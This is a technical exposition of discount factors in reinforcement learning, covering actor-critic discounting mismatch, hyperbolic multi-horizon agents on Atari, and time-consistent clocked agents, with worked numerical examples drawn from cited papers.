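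Sharing parameters doesn't always cause problems. Wang and colleagues tested both updates on a windy 4 × 4 grid in which one parameter controlled the policy in every square. Both reached the best policy the parameter allowed, and the usual update got there faster.

### How large is the mismatch?

Wang and colleagues also bounded how far the correct weighting of states can differ from the distribution of states the agent visits. For episodic tasks, the absolute differences sum to at most 2L(1 − γ), where L is an upper limit on the average episode length. The difference between the two update directions also shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ.

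These bounds are informative only when episodes are short compared with 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and L = 20, the bound on the distributions is 0.4. With L = 1,000 it is 20, although two distributions cannot differ by more than 2 on this measure. The actual mismatch can be large when episodes are long. In an episode of exactly 1,000 steps, the first 100 steps get 63% of the correct weight but only 10% of the usual weight.

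In tests with neural networks on two small grid games and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed arm, the usual and corrected versions generally became more alike as γ approached 1. At lower values of γ, the usual version sometimes learned faster, though in some settings of one grid game the corrected version improved faster at first.

### Restoring the missing factor

*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two objectives a developer might have. If the objective is the discounted return, omitting γᵗ from the actor's update is an error. If the objective is the undiscounted return, the correct factor is 1ᵗ = 1, so the actor's update is right and the critic's discounting causes the bias.

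For the first of these aims, they compared ordinary PPO with DisPPO, which restores the factor. They scored the agents on discounted return in 12 tasks, each combining one of two simulated robots with a discount factor. Ordinary PPO still did better in 8 of the 12.

Their explanation is that DisPPO wastes data. With γ = 0.95, the weights over an episode of 1,000 steps add up to only 20, and steps after the first hundred have almost no influence on the actor. Those later steps can still help a network learn useful features. To test this, they built AuxPPO, whose policy network has two outputs on top of shared layers. One output chooses the actions and learns with weight γᵗ. The other learns with weight 1 − γᵗ and is never used to choose actions, so later steps affect the agent's behaviour almost entirely through the shared layers. AuxPPO improved on DisPPO in all 8 tasks and roughly matched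 ordinary PPO in 5 of them.

They then reversed the sign of every reward after the point where γᵗ fell below 0.05, which is step 59 for γ = 0.95. The later rewards barely affect the discounted return, but they now reward the opposite of what the agent should do early on. Ordinary PPO did much worse than both DisPPO and AuxPPO in 10 of the 12 tasks. Omitting the factor therefore helps when late situations resemble early ones and require similar actions, as they do for a robot that has to keep running.

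### Training with one γ and scoring with another

Most developers care about the undiscounted score but train with γ below 1. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that this is standard practice on Atari, where published results give the total undiscounted reward per episode. He recommends that researchers report both the γ used in training and the γ used in evaluation.

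A different discount factor can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can take 10 now or 12 after five steps. With γ = 0.99, the 12 is worth 12 × 0.99⁵ = 11.4, so the agent waits. With γ = 0.95, the 12 is worth only 9.3, so the agent takes the 10 and gets the lower score. The two options tie at γ = 0.964. Restoring γᵗ in the actor's update wouldn't help, since the agent trained with γ = 0.95 is already maximising its discounted return.

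A lower γ can nevertheless raise the undiscounted score by making the values easier to learn. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several bootstrapping methods, lowering γ is equivalent to keeping the original γ and adding a penalty on large value estimates. Write γₑ for the discount factor used in evaluation. The bootstrapped error with the lower γ can be rearranged as

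r + γV(next) − V = (γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(next) − V − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V]

The last term shrinks each estimate towards zero, as a penalty of (γₑ − γ)/(2γ) times V² would. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is therefore the same as multiplying the rewards by 1.1, adding a penalty of 0.05V² and slightly reducing the learning rate. Like similar penalties, this one limits how closely the estimates can fit chance patterns in a small dataset.

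On 1,000 random 4 × 4 grids, training with a lower γ brought the estimates closer to the true values for γ = 0.99 when data were scarce. The benefit was smaller when the data covered the states unevenly. On simulated robots, Amit and colleagues limited training to 200,000 steps or fewer and scored the agents on undiscounted return. A γ of around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps.

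Zhang and colleagues found a further reason in their undiscounted scenario, where PPO always did best with a critic discount factor below 1. Discounting helped partly by reducing the noise from distant, unpredictable rewards. To test whether noise was the whole explanation, they replaced the discounted critic with one that predicted the undiscounted sum of the next H rewards. When the network learned only the sums up to H, a moderate H usually worked best. But when it always learned the sums for every horizon up to 1,024 steps, longer than any episode, the longest horizon was almost always among the best choices. In that setup, shortening H didn't make the network's task easier, and it no longer helped. This suggests that long-horizon values are harder to represent, even apart from the noise.

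The best discount factor depends on the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust a search algorithm's settings while it ran. With one reward function, discount factors of 0.9998 and 1 gave the most robust results on three of four problem sizes, but with another, larger discount factors tended to do worse.

### Discounting to get shorter answers

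Some developers lower γ to change an agent's behaviour. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on maths problems and multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning. They then scored the models on undiscounted accuracy.

Suppose a model can reason for 400 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or for 200 tokens and be right 85% of the time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9999, the long answer has a value of 0.9 × 0.9999⁴⁰⁰ = 0.86 and the short one 0.83, so the model should reason for longer. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.60 and 0.70, so the model should give the shorter, less accurate answer. Ayoub and colleagues proved that when the model can choose among finitely many policies, the best policy under any γ close enough to 1 is the one with the highest accuracy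 or, if several tie, the one among them with the shortest successful answers.

Their experiments fit this result. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average answer from a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. In a separate test with a smaller model, lowering γ too far reduced accuracy. In *GEM* (2025), a language model guessed a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether to go higher or lower. Training with a lower γ reduced the number of guesses towards the optimum for binary search.

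### Whether the agent keeps to its plans

Neither mismatch makes the trained policy dynamically inconsistent, because after training only the actor chooses actions, and with fixed parameters it keeps to its plan. When the agent trained with γ = 0.95 takes the 10, its choice conflicts with the score its developer reports but not with any earlier plan.

Omitting γᵗ doesn't introduce a preference reversal either. The factor scales all the options at a given step equally, so omitting it changes how much the choice at that step counts in training but leaves the ranking of the options the same.

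Shared parameters complicate this, because the best policy the agent can represent may depend on where it starts. In the three-reward example, let γ be 0.005 instead of 0. From the start state, always taking the first action is the better of the two fixed policies. In the second state, switching to the second action would give a higher discounted return. The agent would also have preferred that switch from the start state, if the parameter had allowed different actions in the two states. Its preferences about the second state never change, so the problem is a limit on which policies it can represent, as with the Q-learner that couldn't go on in both middle states.

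An agent could abandon a plan if γ changed between planning and acting. A developer who follows Nota's result and raises γ during training will eventually move it past 0.964. An agent that had planned to take the reward of 10 will then wait for the 12, without having learned anything about either reward. An agent could also abandon a plan with γ fixed, if one component planned with γ = 0.99 and another acted with γ = 0.95. The system would plan to wait for the 12 but then take the 10. A standard actor-critic agent has no separate planner, but some agents hold several discount factors by design.

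## An Atari agent that discounts hyperbolically

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) trained a deep network to play Atari games with hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic values don't satisfy a Bellman equation, but exponential values do, each with its own equation for its discount factor. The network therefore learned exponential values for several discount factors at once, which were added up to approximate hyperbolic values. Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish had used the same idea in 2009 to model how animals choose.

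Such an agent's preferences are dynamically inconsistent, but whether it is naive or sophisticated about them depends on a detail of how it learns.

### A hyperbola built from exponentials

The general hyperbolic weight is 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. The method rests on the identity

∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

which holds because the integral of γᵏᵗ is γᵏᵗ⁺¹/(kt + 1), and this equals 1/(kt + 1) at γ = 1 and 0 at γ = 0. For k = 1, the average of γ over all discount factors between 0 and 1 is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3, and the average of γ³ is 1/4. These are the hyperbolic weights for delays of one, two and three steps.

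A Q-value is an expected sum of weighted rewards, so averaging the Q-values gives the same result as averaging the weights:

hyperbolic Q(s, a) = ∫₀¹ [Q(s, a) learned with discount factor γᵏ] dγ

This step requires the sums to be finite. Hyperbolic weights such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... add up to infinity, so Fedus and colleagues consider only episodes that end. The step also requires every Q-value in the integral to describe the same policy, which matters a great deal for the agent's plans.

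The same method works for any discount function that is a weighted integral of exponentials. The hyperbola can also be written with a weight of (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1) on each γ. With k = 0.01, this weight is 100γ⁹⁹, which is nearly all very close to γ = 1. This form led to larger errors in early attempts.

An agent can't learn infinitely many Q-functions, so it learns a few and replaces the integral with a sum of rectangles. It multiplies each Q-value by the gap between its γ and the next one. With k = 1 and ten evenly spaced values of γ from 0 to 0.9, a reward one step away gets a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.5. The network has a separate output, or head, for each discount factor. The heads share every layer except the last, so adding more of them takes little extra computation.

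### Discounting as a belief about risk

Fedus and colleagues justify the hyperbolic curve with Paul Sozou's 1998 argument. Suppose an agent survives each step with the same probability γ. It then reaches a reward t steps away before the episode ends with probability γᵗ. An agent that maximises undiscounted reward under this risk therefore makes the same choices as one that faces no risk and discounts exponentially.

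Sozou asked what happens if the risk is constant but the agent doesn't know how large it is. Write the probability of surviving t steps as e^(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate. If the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its overall probability of surviving t steps is

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

A simpler example shows why uncertainty flattens the discount curve. Suppose the agent survives each step with probability 0.9 in half of all episodes and 0.5 in the other half. Its chance of surviving one step is 0.70, two steps 0.53 and three steps 0.43. The first step multiplies the chance by 0.70, the second by 0.76 and the third by 0.81, because longer episodes are mostly the safer ones.

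Other beliefs about the risk produce other curves, and the curve is exponential only if λ is known with certainty. For example, if λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and k, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

The argument supports the hyperbolic curve at the start of an episode, but it doesn't show that the agent should restart the curve at every step. An agent that has survived for a while has reason to think the risk is low, and a policy that ignores elapsed time can't use that evidence.

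### Pathworld

To test the method, Fedus and colleagues built a small problem called Pathworld, in which the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end, so longer paths have larger rewards, but the agent is more likely to die on the way. In each test episode, the environment draws a hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05 and doesn't reveal it to the agent. The agent trained without any hazard, using hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05.

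By Sozou's argument, path i has a true value of i/(1 + 0.05i²). The table compares some of these values with those of an agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.975.

| Path | Steps | Reward | True value | Value at γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| 9 | 81 | 9 | 1.78 | 1.16 |

The exponential agent picks path 4, which is as good as any. But it overvalues the shorter paths and undervalues the long one. If only paths 2 and 9 were open, it would pick path 2, the worse of the two.

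Fedus and colleagues measured the mean squared error of the values over all paths. It was 0.002 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.566 for γ = 0.975, the best single discount factor they tried. It was 1.461 for γ = 0.95 and 2.288 for γ = 0.99.

This comparison favours the hyperbolic agent, because its k matched the true distribution exactly. With k = 0.1 its error was 0.493, slightly better than the best exponential agent. With k = 0.025 the error was 0.814, and with k = 0.2 it was 1.281. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, against 0.266 for the exponential agent with γ = 0.975. A hyperbolic curve with roughly the right steepness is therefore a reasonable guess when the risk is uncertain, but a well-tuned exponential can do about as well.

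Pathworld can't be used to test whether the agent keeps its plans, because the agent makes only one decision per episode. After choosing a path, it walks to the end or dies, with no chance to turn back from a long path towards a shorter one. A hyperbolic agent whose preferences would reverse halfway along therefore behaves the same as one whose preferences would not.

### Many horizons on Atari

Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting on Atari games, which involve long sequences of decisions. They added the extra heads to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and had the agent act on the hyperbolic sum of the heads' values. This agent, called Hyper-Rainbow, scored higher than ordinary Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games.

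Unlike Rainbow, Hyper-Rainbow learns values over many horizons and acts on hyperbolic values. To separate the effects of these changes, Fedus and colleagues trained Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same values but acts on a single exponentially discounted one. It did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, and the difference was not significant. The improvement over Rainbow therefore seems to come from learning the extra values. Predicting rewards over several horizons is an auxiliary task, an additional prediction problem that can help the shared layers learn useful features even if the agent never acts on the predictions.

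Across 60 games, Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow in 39, lower in 18 and the same in 3. It scored about 65,000 in Seaquest, compared with Rainbow's 11,800, but only about 900 in Private Eye, compared with Rainbow's 21,600. With only three runs per game, some of these differences may be due to chance. The extra heads also improved C51, one of the algorithms combined in Rainbow, in 9 of 10 games.

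We shouldn't expect hyperbolic discounting to help much on Atari. Fedus and colleagues expect it to help most when the risk is uncertain and the agent has to choose between small near rewards and large distant ones. The only added risk in these games comes from "sticky" actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous move.

The agent's discounting may also have been less hyperbolic than its name suggests. Values become unstable to learn as γ approaches 1, so Fedus and colleagues capped the discount factors. Their published settings for the multi-horizon agents use k = 0.01, ten heads and a maximum of 0.99, which by their formula gives discount factors between about 0.97 and 0.99. Stopping the integral at 0.99 multiplies the hyperbolic weight by 0.99ᵗ, along with a constant that doesn't affect choices:

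| Delay in steps | Hyperbola, k = 0.01 | Hyperbola with the cap | Exponential, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

If Hyper-Rainbow used these settings, it gave less weight to distant rewards than the exponential agent it was compared with, whereas a true hyperbolic agent with k = 0.01 would have given them more. The cap on the discount factor matters in Pathworld too, where lowering it from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error from 0.002 to 0.233. The Atari result is therefore weak evidence about hyperbolic discounting itself, but still good evidence for the auxiliary task.

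The capped curve still isn't exponential, so the agent's preferences can reverse. Suppose it can take a reward of 10 or wait fifty steps for a reward of 20. When the 10 is available, the 20 is worth 20 × 0.99⁵⁰/1.5 = 8.1, so the agent takes the 10. Two hundred steps earlier, the 20 is worth 0.46 and the 10 is worth 0.45, so it plans to wait. Game scores can't show whether this ever happened, because they don't measure what the agent would have preferred earlier.

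In *Efficient Multi-Horizon Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ali, Nafi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a deeper network and five heads. They used Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels, and tested the agents on levels not used in training. Learning over many horizons generally matched or beat ordinary Rainbow. In most games, acting hyperbolically was slightly better than acting on the largest discount factor, and it was also better in the combined scores.

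Ali and colleagues conclude that learning over many horizons is more than an auxiliary task, because using all the horizons to choose actions also helps. But their heads had discount factors of about 0.91, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, so the hyperbolic agent was again more short-sighted than the one that acted on 0.99 alone. They also tried acting on the smallest discount factor alone, which did worse, but they didn't try any of those in between. A single discount factor of 0.97 or 0.98 might have done as well as the hyperbolic mixture.

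### How the heads produce a reversal

Suppose such an agent has k = 1, a head for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and exact values. In the 10-or-15 choice, the heads with γ below 2/3 rank the 10 first, and those with a higher γ rank the 15 first. These rankings don't change with distance, because each head discounts exponentially.

Each group's contribution to the sum depends on how far away the rewards are. At the choice, the impatient heads together contribute 3.33 in favour of the 10 and the patient heads only 0.83 in favour of the 15, so the agent takes the 10 by a margin of 2.5. Five steps earlier, both rewards are worth almost nothing to the impatient heads. With γ = 0.5, for example, the 10 is worth only 10 × 0.5⁵ = 0.31. The impatient heads together now contribute 0.02 in favour of the 10, while the patient heads contribute 0.50 in favour of the 15, so the agent prefers to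 wait.

An agent that acted on a single head would keep to its plans. The inconsistency comes from combining the heads with the same fixed weights at every step, because heads with high discount factors dominate the sum when rewards are far away and heads with low discount factors dominate it when rewards are close.

### Which action the next step assumes

To value a route that leads to the choice, the agent must make an assumption about what it will do there. Each head bootstraps from its own estimate for the next state and some next action. The derivation of the hyperbolic Q-value doesn't specify how to pick that action, but it requires all heads to evaluate the same policy.

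If each head picks the action it values most, as in ordinary Q-learning, the impatient heads assume that the agent will take the 10 and the patient heads assume that it will take the 15. From five steps away, the sum over all heads is

∫₀^(2/3) 10γ⁵ dγ + ∫_(2/3)^1 15γ⁶ dγ = 0.15 + 2.02 = 2.16

(the rounded terms add up to 2.17, but the exact total is 2.164). This is the value of the open route, on which the agent can still choose when it arrives. A bound route would lead to the 15 after the same six steps but offer no chance to take the 10. Every head's value would then be based on the 15, and the sum would be 15/7 = 2.14. The agent prefers the open route and would give up as much as 0.02 in value to be able to choose later. When it arrives, it takes the 10, which was worth only 10/6 = 1.67 at the start.

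This agent is naive. It expects more from the open route than it will get, and it sees no reason to bind itself. It values the open route at 2.16, slightly more than the 2.14 that the naive agent of economics gives it. The value of 2.16 doesn't correspond to any plan, because no agent can take the 10 for some of its heads and the 15 for the others. Suppose a side road offers a reward of 12.9 after five steps, which is worth 12.9/6 = 2.15. The naive agent of economics takes the side road, but the agent with separately maximising heads doesn't.

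The mistake resembles delusional bias, but a larger network wouldn't help here, because the heads assume different actions in the same state and the agent can take only one.

Alternatively, every head can use the action the agent will actually take, which is to take the 10. Each head then bootstraps from the value of the 10, even if its own estimate for the 15 is higher. From five steps away, the sum is ∫₀¹ 10γ⁵ dγ = 1.67, which is exactly what the agent will get, discounted by its own weights at that point. This agent is sophisticated and prefers the bound route because that route is still worth 2.14.

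A designer could also compute every head's values using the action that one particular head ranks first, such as the head with the largest γ. All the values would then be based on the agent waiting for the 15, and the open route would be worth 2.14. The heads would share a common policy, as required, but the agent won't follow it, which makes it exactly the naive agent of economics.

| Next action assumed in the targets | Open route | Bound route | Action at the choice | Most it would give up to be bound |
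|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head's own best | 2.16 | 2.14 | Take the 10 | Nothing |
| Best for the largest γ | 2.14 | 2.14 | Take the 10 | Nothing |
| The agent's actual action | 1.67 | 2.14 | Take the 10 | 0.48 |

All three agents take the 10 if they reach the choice with both options open, because no decisions follow it. The rules differ only in how they value the routes to that choice.

### A recent agent with one policy for all heads

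*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) states explicitly that its heads all evaluate the agent's real behaviour, including its random exploratory moves. The heads are ten tables of values with discount factors from 0.5 to 1, and the agent acts on a weighted mixture of them. Each head bootstraps from the average value of the next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one.

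With this rule and the hyperbolic weights above, an agent that picks at random 5% of the time would take the 15 2.5% of the time. It would value the open route at 0.975 × 1.67 + 0.025 × 2.14 = 1.68, so it would still prefer to be bound.

However, the actual agent of Samiei and colleagues doesn't discount hyperbolically. A small network sets the weights of the heads separately in each state and learns to make the mixture predict the undiscounted return. The agent's preferences would be consistent if the network put all the weight on the same discount factor in every state. But if it favours heads with high discount factors in one state and heads with low ones in a later state, the preferences can also reverse. Bootstrapping from the actual policy makes the agent's value estimates account for such a reversal but doesn't prevent it.

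Samiei and colleagues tested the agent on three consecutive grid tasks of 4,000 episodes each. Its return stayed between 36 and 40 out of a possible 40. In the third task, it had to reach a large reward before it disappeared and then collect smaller ones. It learned to get the large reward in every run, although in about half the runs it gave more weight to discount factors that did poorly on that task when used alone. The experiment shows that an agent can use several horizons without every head maximising separately, but it measured only the agent's returns and did not examine its plans.

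### Was the Atari agent naive?

Fedus and colleagues do not specify which next action the heads use in their targets, so it is unclear whether their agent was sophisticated or naive. Their derivation uses the same policy π for every Q-value, whatever the discount factor. If the trained heads also did this, and the agent acted on π, it was sophisticated. But the paper also describes the heads as learned by standard Q-learning, which could mean that each head used the next action that maximised its own Q-value. In that case the agent was naive, and its combined values could be too high to be the hyperbolic values of any policy.

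The paper's experiments don't settle the matter either. In Pathworld, all three rules give the same values because the agent makes no more decisions after it picks a path. On Atari, the rules could lead to different play, but the paper reports only one version of Hyper-Rainbow, and a score wouldn't show whether the agent had foreseen its own later choices.

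## The same agent given a clock

A hyperbolic agent's preferences reverse because it measures every delay from the present, restarting its discount curve at each step. The Atari agent of Fedus and colleagues works this way, since its policy depends only on the current state. If the agent also knows how many steps have passed since the episode began, it can measure every delay from the start of the episode instead. It then sticks to its plans while still discounting hyperbolically.

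In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) objected that the Atari agent's fixed policy can't represent preferences that change over time. Their own method uses a value function that depends on elapsed time as well as state. If S(t) is the weight given at the start to a reward t steps later, then at time t their agent weights a reward at a later time τ by S(τ)/S(t). An agent that restarts its discount curve at time t would weight the same reward by S(τ − t).

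Suppose an agent with weights S(t) = 1/(1 + t) starts five steps before the 10-or-15 choice. When it arrives, the 15 is one step away and has a weight of S(6)/S(5) = (1/7)/(1/6) = 6/7. The agent compares 10 with 15 × 6/7 = 12.86 and waits, as it planned to. The restarting agent uses S(1) = 1/2, so it values the 15 at 7.5 and takes the 10.

### What the agent learns by surviving

The new weights also follow from Sozou's interpretation of discounting as a belief about risk. If S(t) is the chance of surviving t steps, then an agent still alive at t has a chance S(τ)/S(t) of surviving until τ.

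In the earlier example, the chance of surviving each step was 0.9 in half of all episodes (the safe ones) and 0.5 in the other half. Once an agent has survived five steps, the probability that it is in a safe episode is 95%, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and 0.5⁵ is only 0.03. Its chance of surviving the next step has risen from 0.70 to 0.88.

Schultheis and colleagues assume that the agent's initial beliefs about the hazard rate follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. The expected hazard rate is then α/β at the start and α/(β + t) after the agent has survived for time t. The weights 1/(1 + t) correspond to α = β = 1, so surviving five steps lowers the expected hazard rate from 1 to 1/6. The agent only has to remember the elapsed time, because its only evidence about the hazard rate is that it has survived that long.

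This evidence changes how steeply the agent discounts, but it doesn't change the plan. The plan to wait for the 15 was already for the case in which the agent reached the choice alive, since it would get nothing otherwise, so arriving alive gives it no reason to reconsider.

After five steps, the restarting agent still judges the risk as if the episode had just begun. This would be wrong even if the environment drew a new hazard rate at every step. The chance of surviving each step would then be 1/2, whatever had happened before, so the correct weights would be exponential, (1/2)ᵗ.

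Schultheis and colleagues tested their method on two small simulated problems, using a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation and a complete model of each environment. In the first, the agent could spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it and earn interest. It spent at first, and began to invest once it had survived long enough to expect a low risk. In the second, a small reward lay nearby on one side and a large one further away on the other. The agent went to the small reward, stayed for a while, then left for the large one. With exponential discounting, the best action in a given state didn't depend on the time.

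### A different discount factor at each step

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, applied the same idea to Atari. Write dₜ for the weight of a reward at step t, measured from the start of the episode. The Bellman equation for the best policy then becomes

Qₜ(s, a) = expected value of [reward + (dₜ₊₁/dₜ) × highest Qₜ₊₁ in the next state]

A separate discount factor for each step reproduces hyperbolic discounting, which no single γ can do. With weights 1/(1 + t), the factor is 1/2 for the first step, 2/3 for the second and 10/11 for the tenth. In the 10-or-15 choice, waiting is worth 12.86 at step 5. Discounting that value back to the start multiplies it by 5/6, 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which gives 2.14, the same value the plan to wait had at the start.

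*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers a more general case where the discount factor can depend on the transition as well as the time. It proves that at least one optimal policy always picks the same action in a given state at a given time.

The direct way to solve the time-dependent equation is to work backwards from a known last step, which an Atari game doesn't have. Moghimi and colleagues therefore kept the separate heads used by Fedus and colleagues, each with its own γ, and changed how the agent combines them. At step t, the agent multiplies each head's original weight by that head's γᵗ. The network also takes t as an input.

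Without the clock, the impatient heads outweighed the patient ones at the moment of choice, by 3.33 to 0.83. When the agent started five steps earlier, the new rule multiplies each head's contribution by γ⁵. The totals become 0.02 for the 10 and 0.50 for the 15, the same as when the agent made its plan, so it waits for the 15.

Every head bootstraps from the action that the combined agent ranks first, so all the values describe one policy. That policy waits for the 15, so the agent values the open route at 2.14, the same as the bound route, and would give up nothing to be bound. Unlike the naive agents, it correctly predicts its own actions.

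### Why the most patient head takes over

Multiplying by γᵗ shifts weight towards the heads with high discount factors. If two heads with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 start with equal weights, the γ = 0.99 head has 72% of the total weight after 10 steps and 99% after 50.

In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1994) studied agents that maximise a sum of returns with different discount factors. They showed that in some problems, every stationary policy falls short of the best policy by more than some fixed amount. But if there are finitely many states and actions, there is a best policy that depends only on the state and the time, and after some step depends only on the state.

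Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, explains why the policy eventually stops changing. Judged by the largest discount factor alone, any wrong action causes at least some minimum loss. The most that an action could gain under the other discount factors shrinks relative to this loss as time passes. Once the possible gain is smaller than the loss, the best action must be one that is optimal under the largest discount factor. If several actions tie under that factor, the next largest decides between them.

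Suppose an agent has the discount curve 0.9 × 0.5ᵗ + 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ and could meet the 10-or-15 choice at any step. The head with γ = 0.5 values the 10 more by 2.5, and the head with γ = 0.9 values the 15 more by 3.5. At step 3, the weighted margins are 0.28 for the 10 and 0.26 for the 15, so the agent takes the 10. At step 4, they are 0.14 and 0.23, so it waits for the 15, as it does at every later step.

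A true hyperbola has no largest discount factor below 1. *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) extended the theorem to some infinite sums of exponentials, but not to hyperbolas, which eventually decline more slowly than any exponential. An agent with weights 1/(1 + t) and a clock becomes more patient without limit. After more than 999 steps, it will wait one step to get 10.01 instead of 10. An agent whose largest γ is 0.99 will never do so, because 10.01 × 0.99 is about 9.91.

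Adding the clock also turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single discount factor, as Feinberg and Shwartz explain in their later review, *Mixed Criteria*. Carmon gives the construction. For the curve above, the agent discounts all rewards with γ = 0.9 and also multiplies a reward at step t by 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5/0.9)ᵗ. The clocked agent is therefore an exponential agent whose rewards lose value on a fixed schedule, as in Strotz's birthday champagne example, where the weight is tied to the date.

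### Fifty Atari games

Moghimi and colleagues compared the clocked agent with a restarting version on 50 Atari games, training each for 40 million frames with three runs per game. The clocked agent scored higher in 39 games, with a mean gain of 39.9% and a median gain of 18.1%.

Some of this gain could come just from having the time as an input, which can help a network predict rewards. They therefore trained a restarting agent that received the time but kept its original head weights. They also compared the clocked agent with two exponential agents that did not receive the time. One learned a single value function with γ = 0.99. The other learned the same ten heads as the clocked agent but acted only on the one with the largest γ.

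| Clocked agent compared with | Games with a higher score | Mean gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting agent | 39 of 50 | 39.9% | 18.1% |
| Restarting agent that sees the time | 33 of 50 | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Exponential agent, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | – | 51.3% |
| Exponential agent, largest of ten γs | 36 of 50 | – | 17.0% |

Moghimi and colleagues attribute the clocked agent's gain over the time-aware restarting agent to time consistency, but the two agents also differ in how impatient they are. The published formula for spacing the heads gives the first head γ = 0 and about a third of the total weight. The restarting agents apply this weight at every step, so they value a reward one step later at about 65% of an immediate one. The hyperbola they are meant to approximate, with k = 0.05, would give 95%. In the clocked agent, the γ = 0 head has no weight after the first step, because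 0ᵗ is then 0, and the agent values a reward one step later at 97% or more of an immediate one.

The scores are undiscounted sums of clipped rewards over each episode, so an agent that is too impatient would probably score lower even if it kept to all its plans. A finer set of heads would reduce this difference between the agents and make the comparison more informative.

The restarting agent may not have been naive. Moghimi and colleagues describe it as a variant of their algorithm, and in that algorithm every head bootstraps from the combined agent's choice. If the variant does the same, it correctly predicts its later choices, so it never abandons a plan it expected to keep. It could still do worse when judged by the standard of the first step, as the sophisticated agent does when it takes the side road.

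The exponential agents' preferences are as consistent as the clocked agent's, so inconsistency can't explain their lower scores. Excessive impatience can't explain the result for the agent that acted on the largest γ, which was about 0.9985 by the same formula. However, that agent didn't see the time, and the clocked agent's smaller lead over the time-aware restarting agent suggests that seeing the time helps. Separating these effects would require a comparison with an exponential agent that also sees the time, which the paper doesn't report.

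The results are good evidence that the clocked method works better than the alternatives under these training conditions, but much weaker evidence that consistency is the reason. Scores also can't show whether an agent ever abandoned a plan.

### Two meanings of "preference reversal"

Both papers argue that a fixed policy can't capture preference reversals. People use "preference reversal" for two different things, which is why this claim may seem backwards when the restarting agent is the one that plans to wait but then takes the 10.

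An agent's choice can depend on the date it is offered. In an example that Moghimi and colleagues take from Fedus and colleagues, an agent chooses between $1 at time t and $1.10 at time t + 1. It takes the $1 if t = 0 but waits if t = 365. The clocked agent does the same in the 10-or-15 choice, taking the 10 at step 0 but waiting at step 5. The restarting agent takes the 10 no matter when it reaches the choice.

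The other is a plan that the agent abandons on arrival. Unlike the clocked agent, the restarting agent can reverse itself this way.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that help to separate these cases:

- Preferences are stationary if, judged from one moment, delaying both rewards equally never changes their ranking.
- They are time-invariant if the ranking depends only on how far away the rewards are, and not on the date of the judgement.
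- They are time-consistent if the ranking of two rewards with fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. An agent with non-stationary preferences can therefore be time-consistent only if its preferences aren't time-invariant, and the clock removes that invariance.

| Agent | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
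|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, fixed γ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, restarting | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic, clocked | No | No | Yes |
| Exponential, γ changes between planning and acting | Yes | No | No |

People show similar combinations. In Halevy's experiments, at least half of the subjects made time-consistent choices, but only three-quarters of them made stationary choices. About half of those with inconsistent choices had stationary preferences, like the agent in the last row. A choice that varies with the date is therefore poor evidence that someone will abandon a plan.

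Groups face the same trade-off. Millner and Heal argue in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that a society's combined preferences can't be stationary, but can be time-consistent if they aren't time-invariant. The heads of an agent given a clock combine in much the same way.

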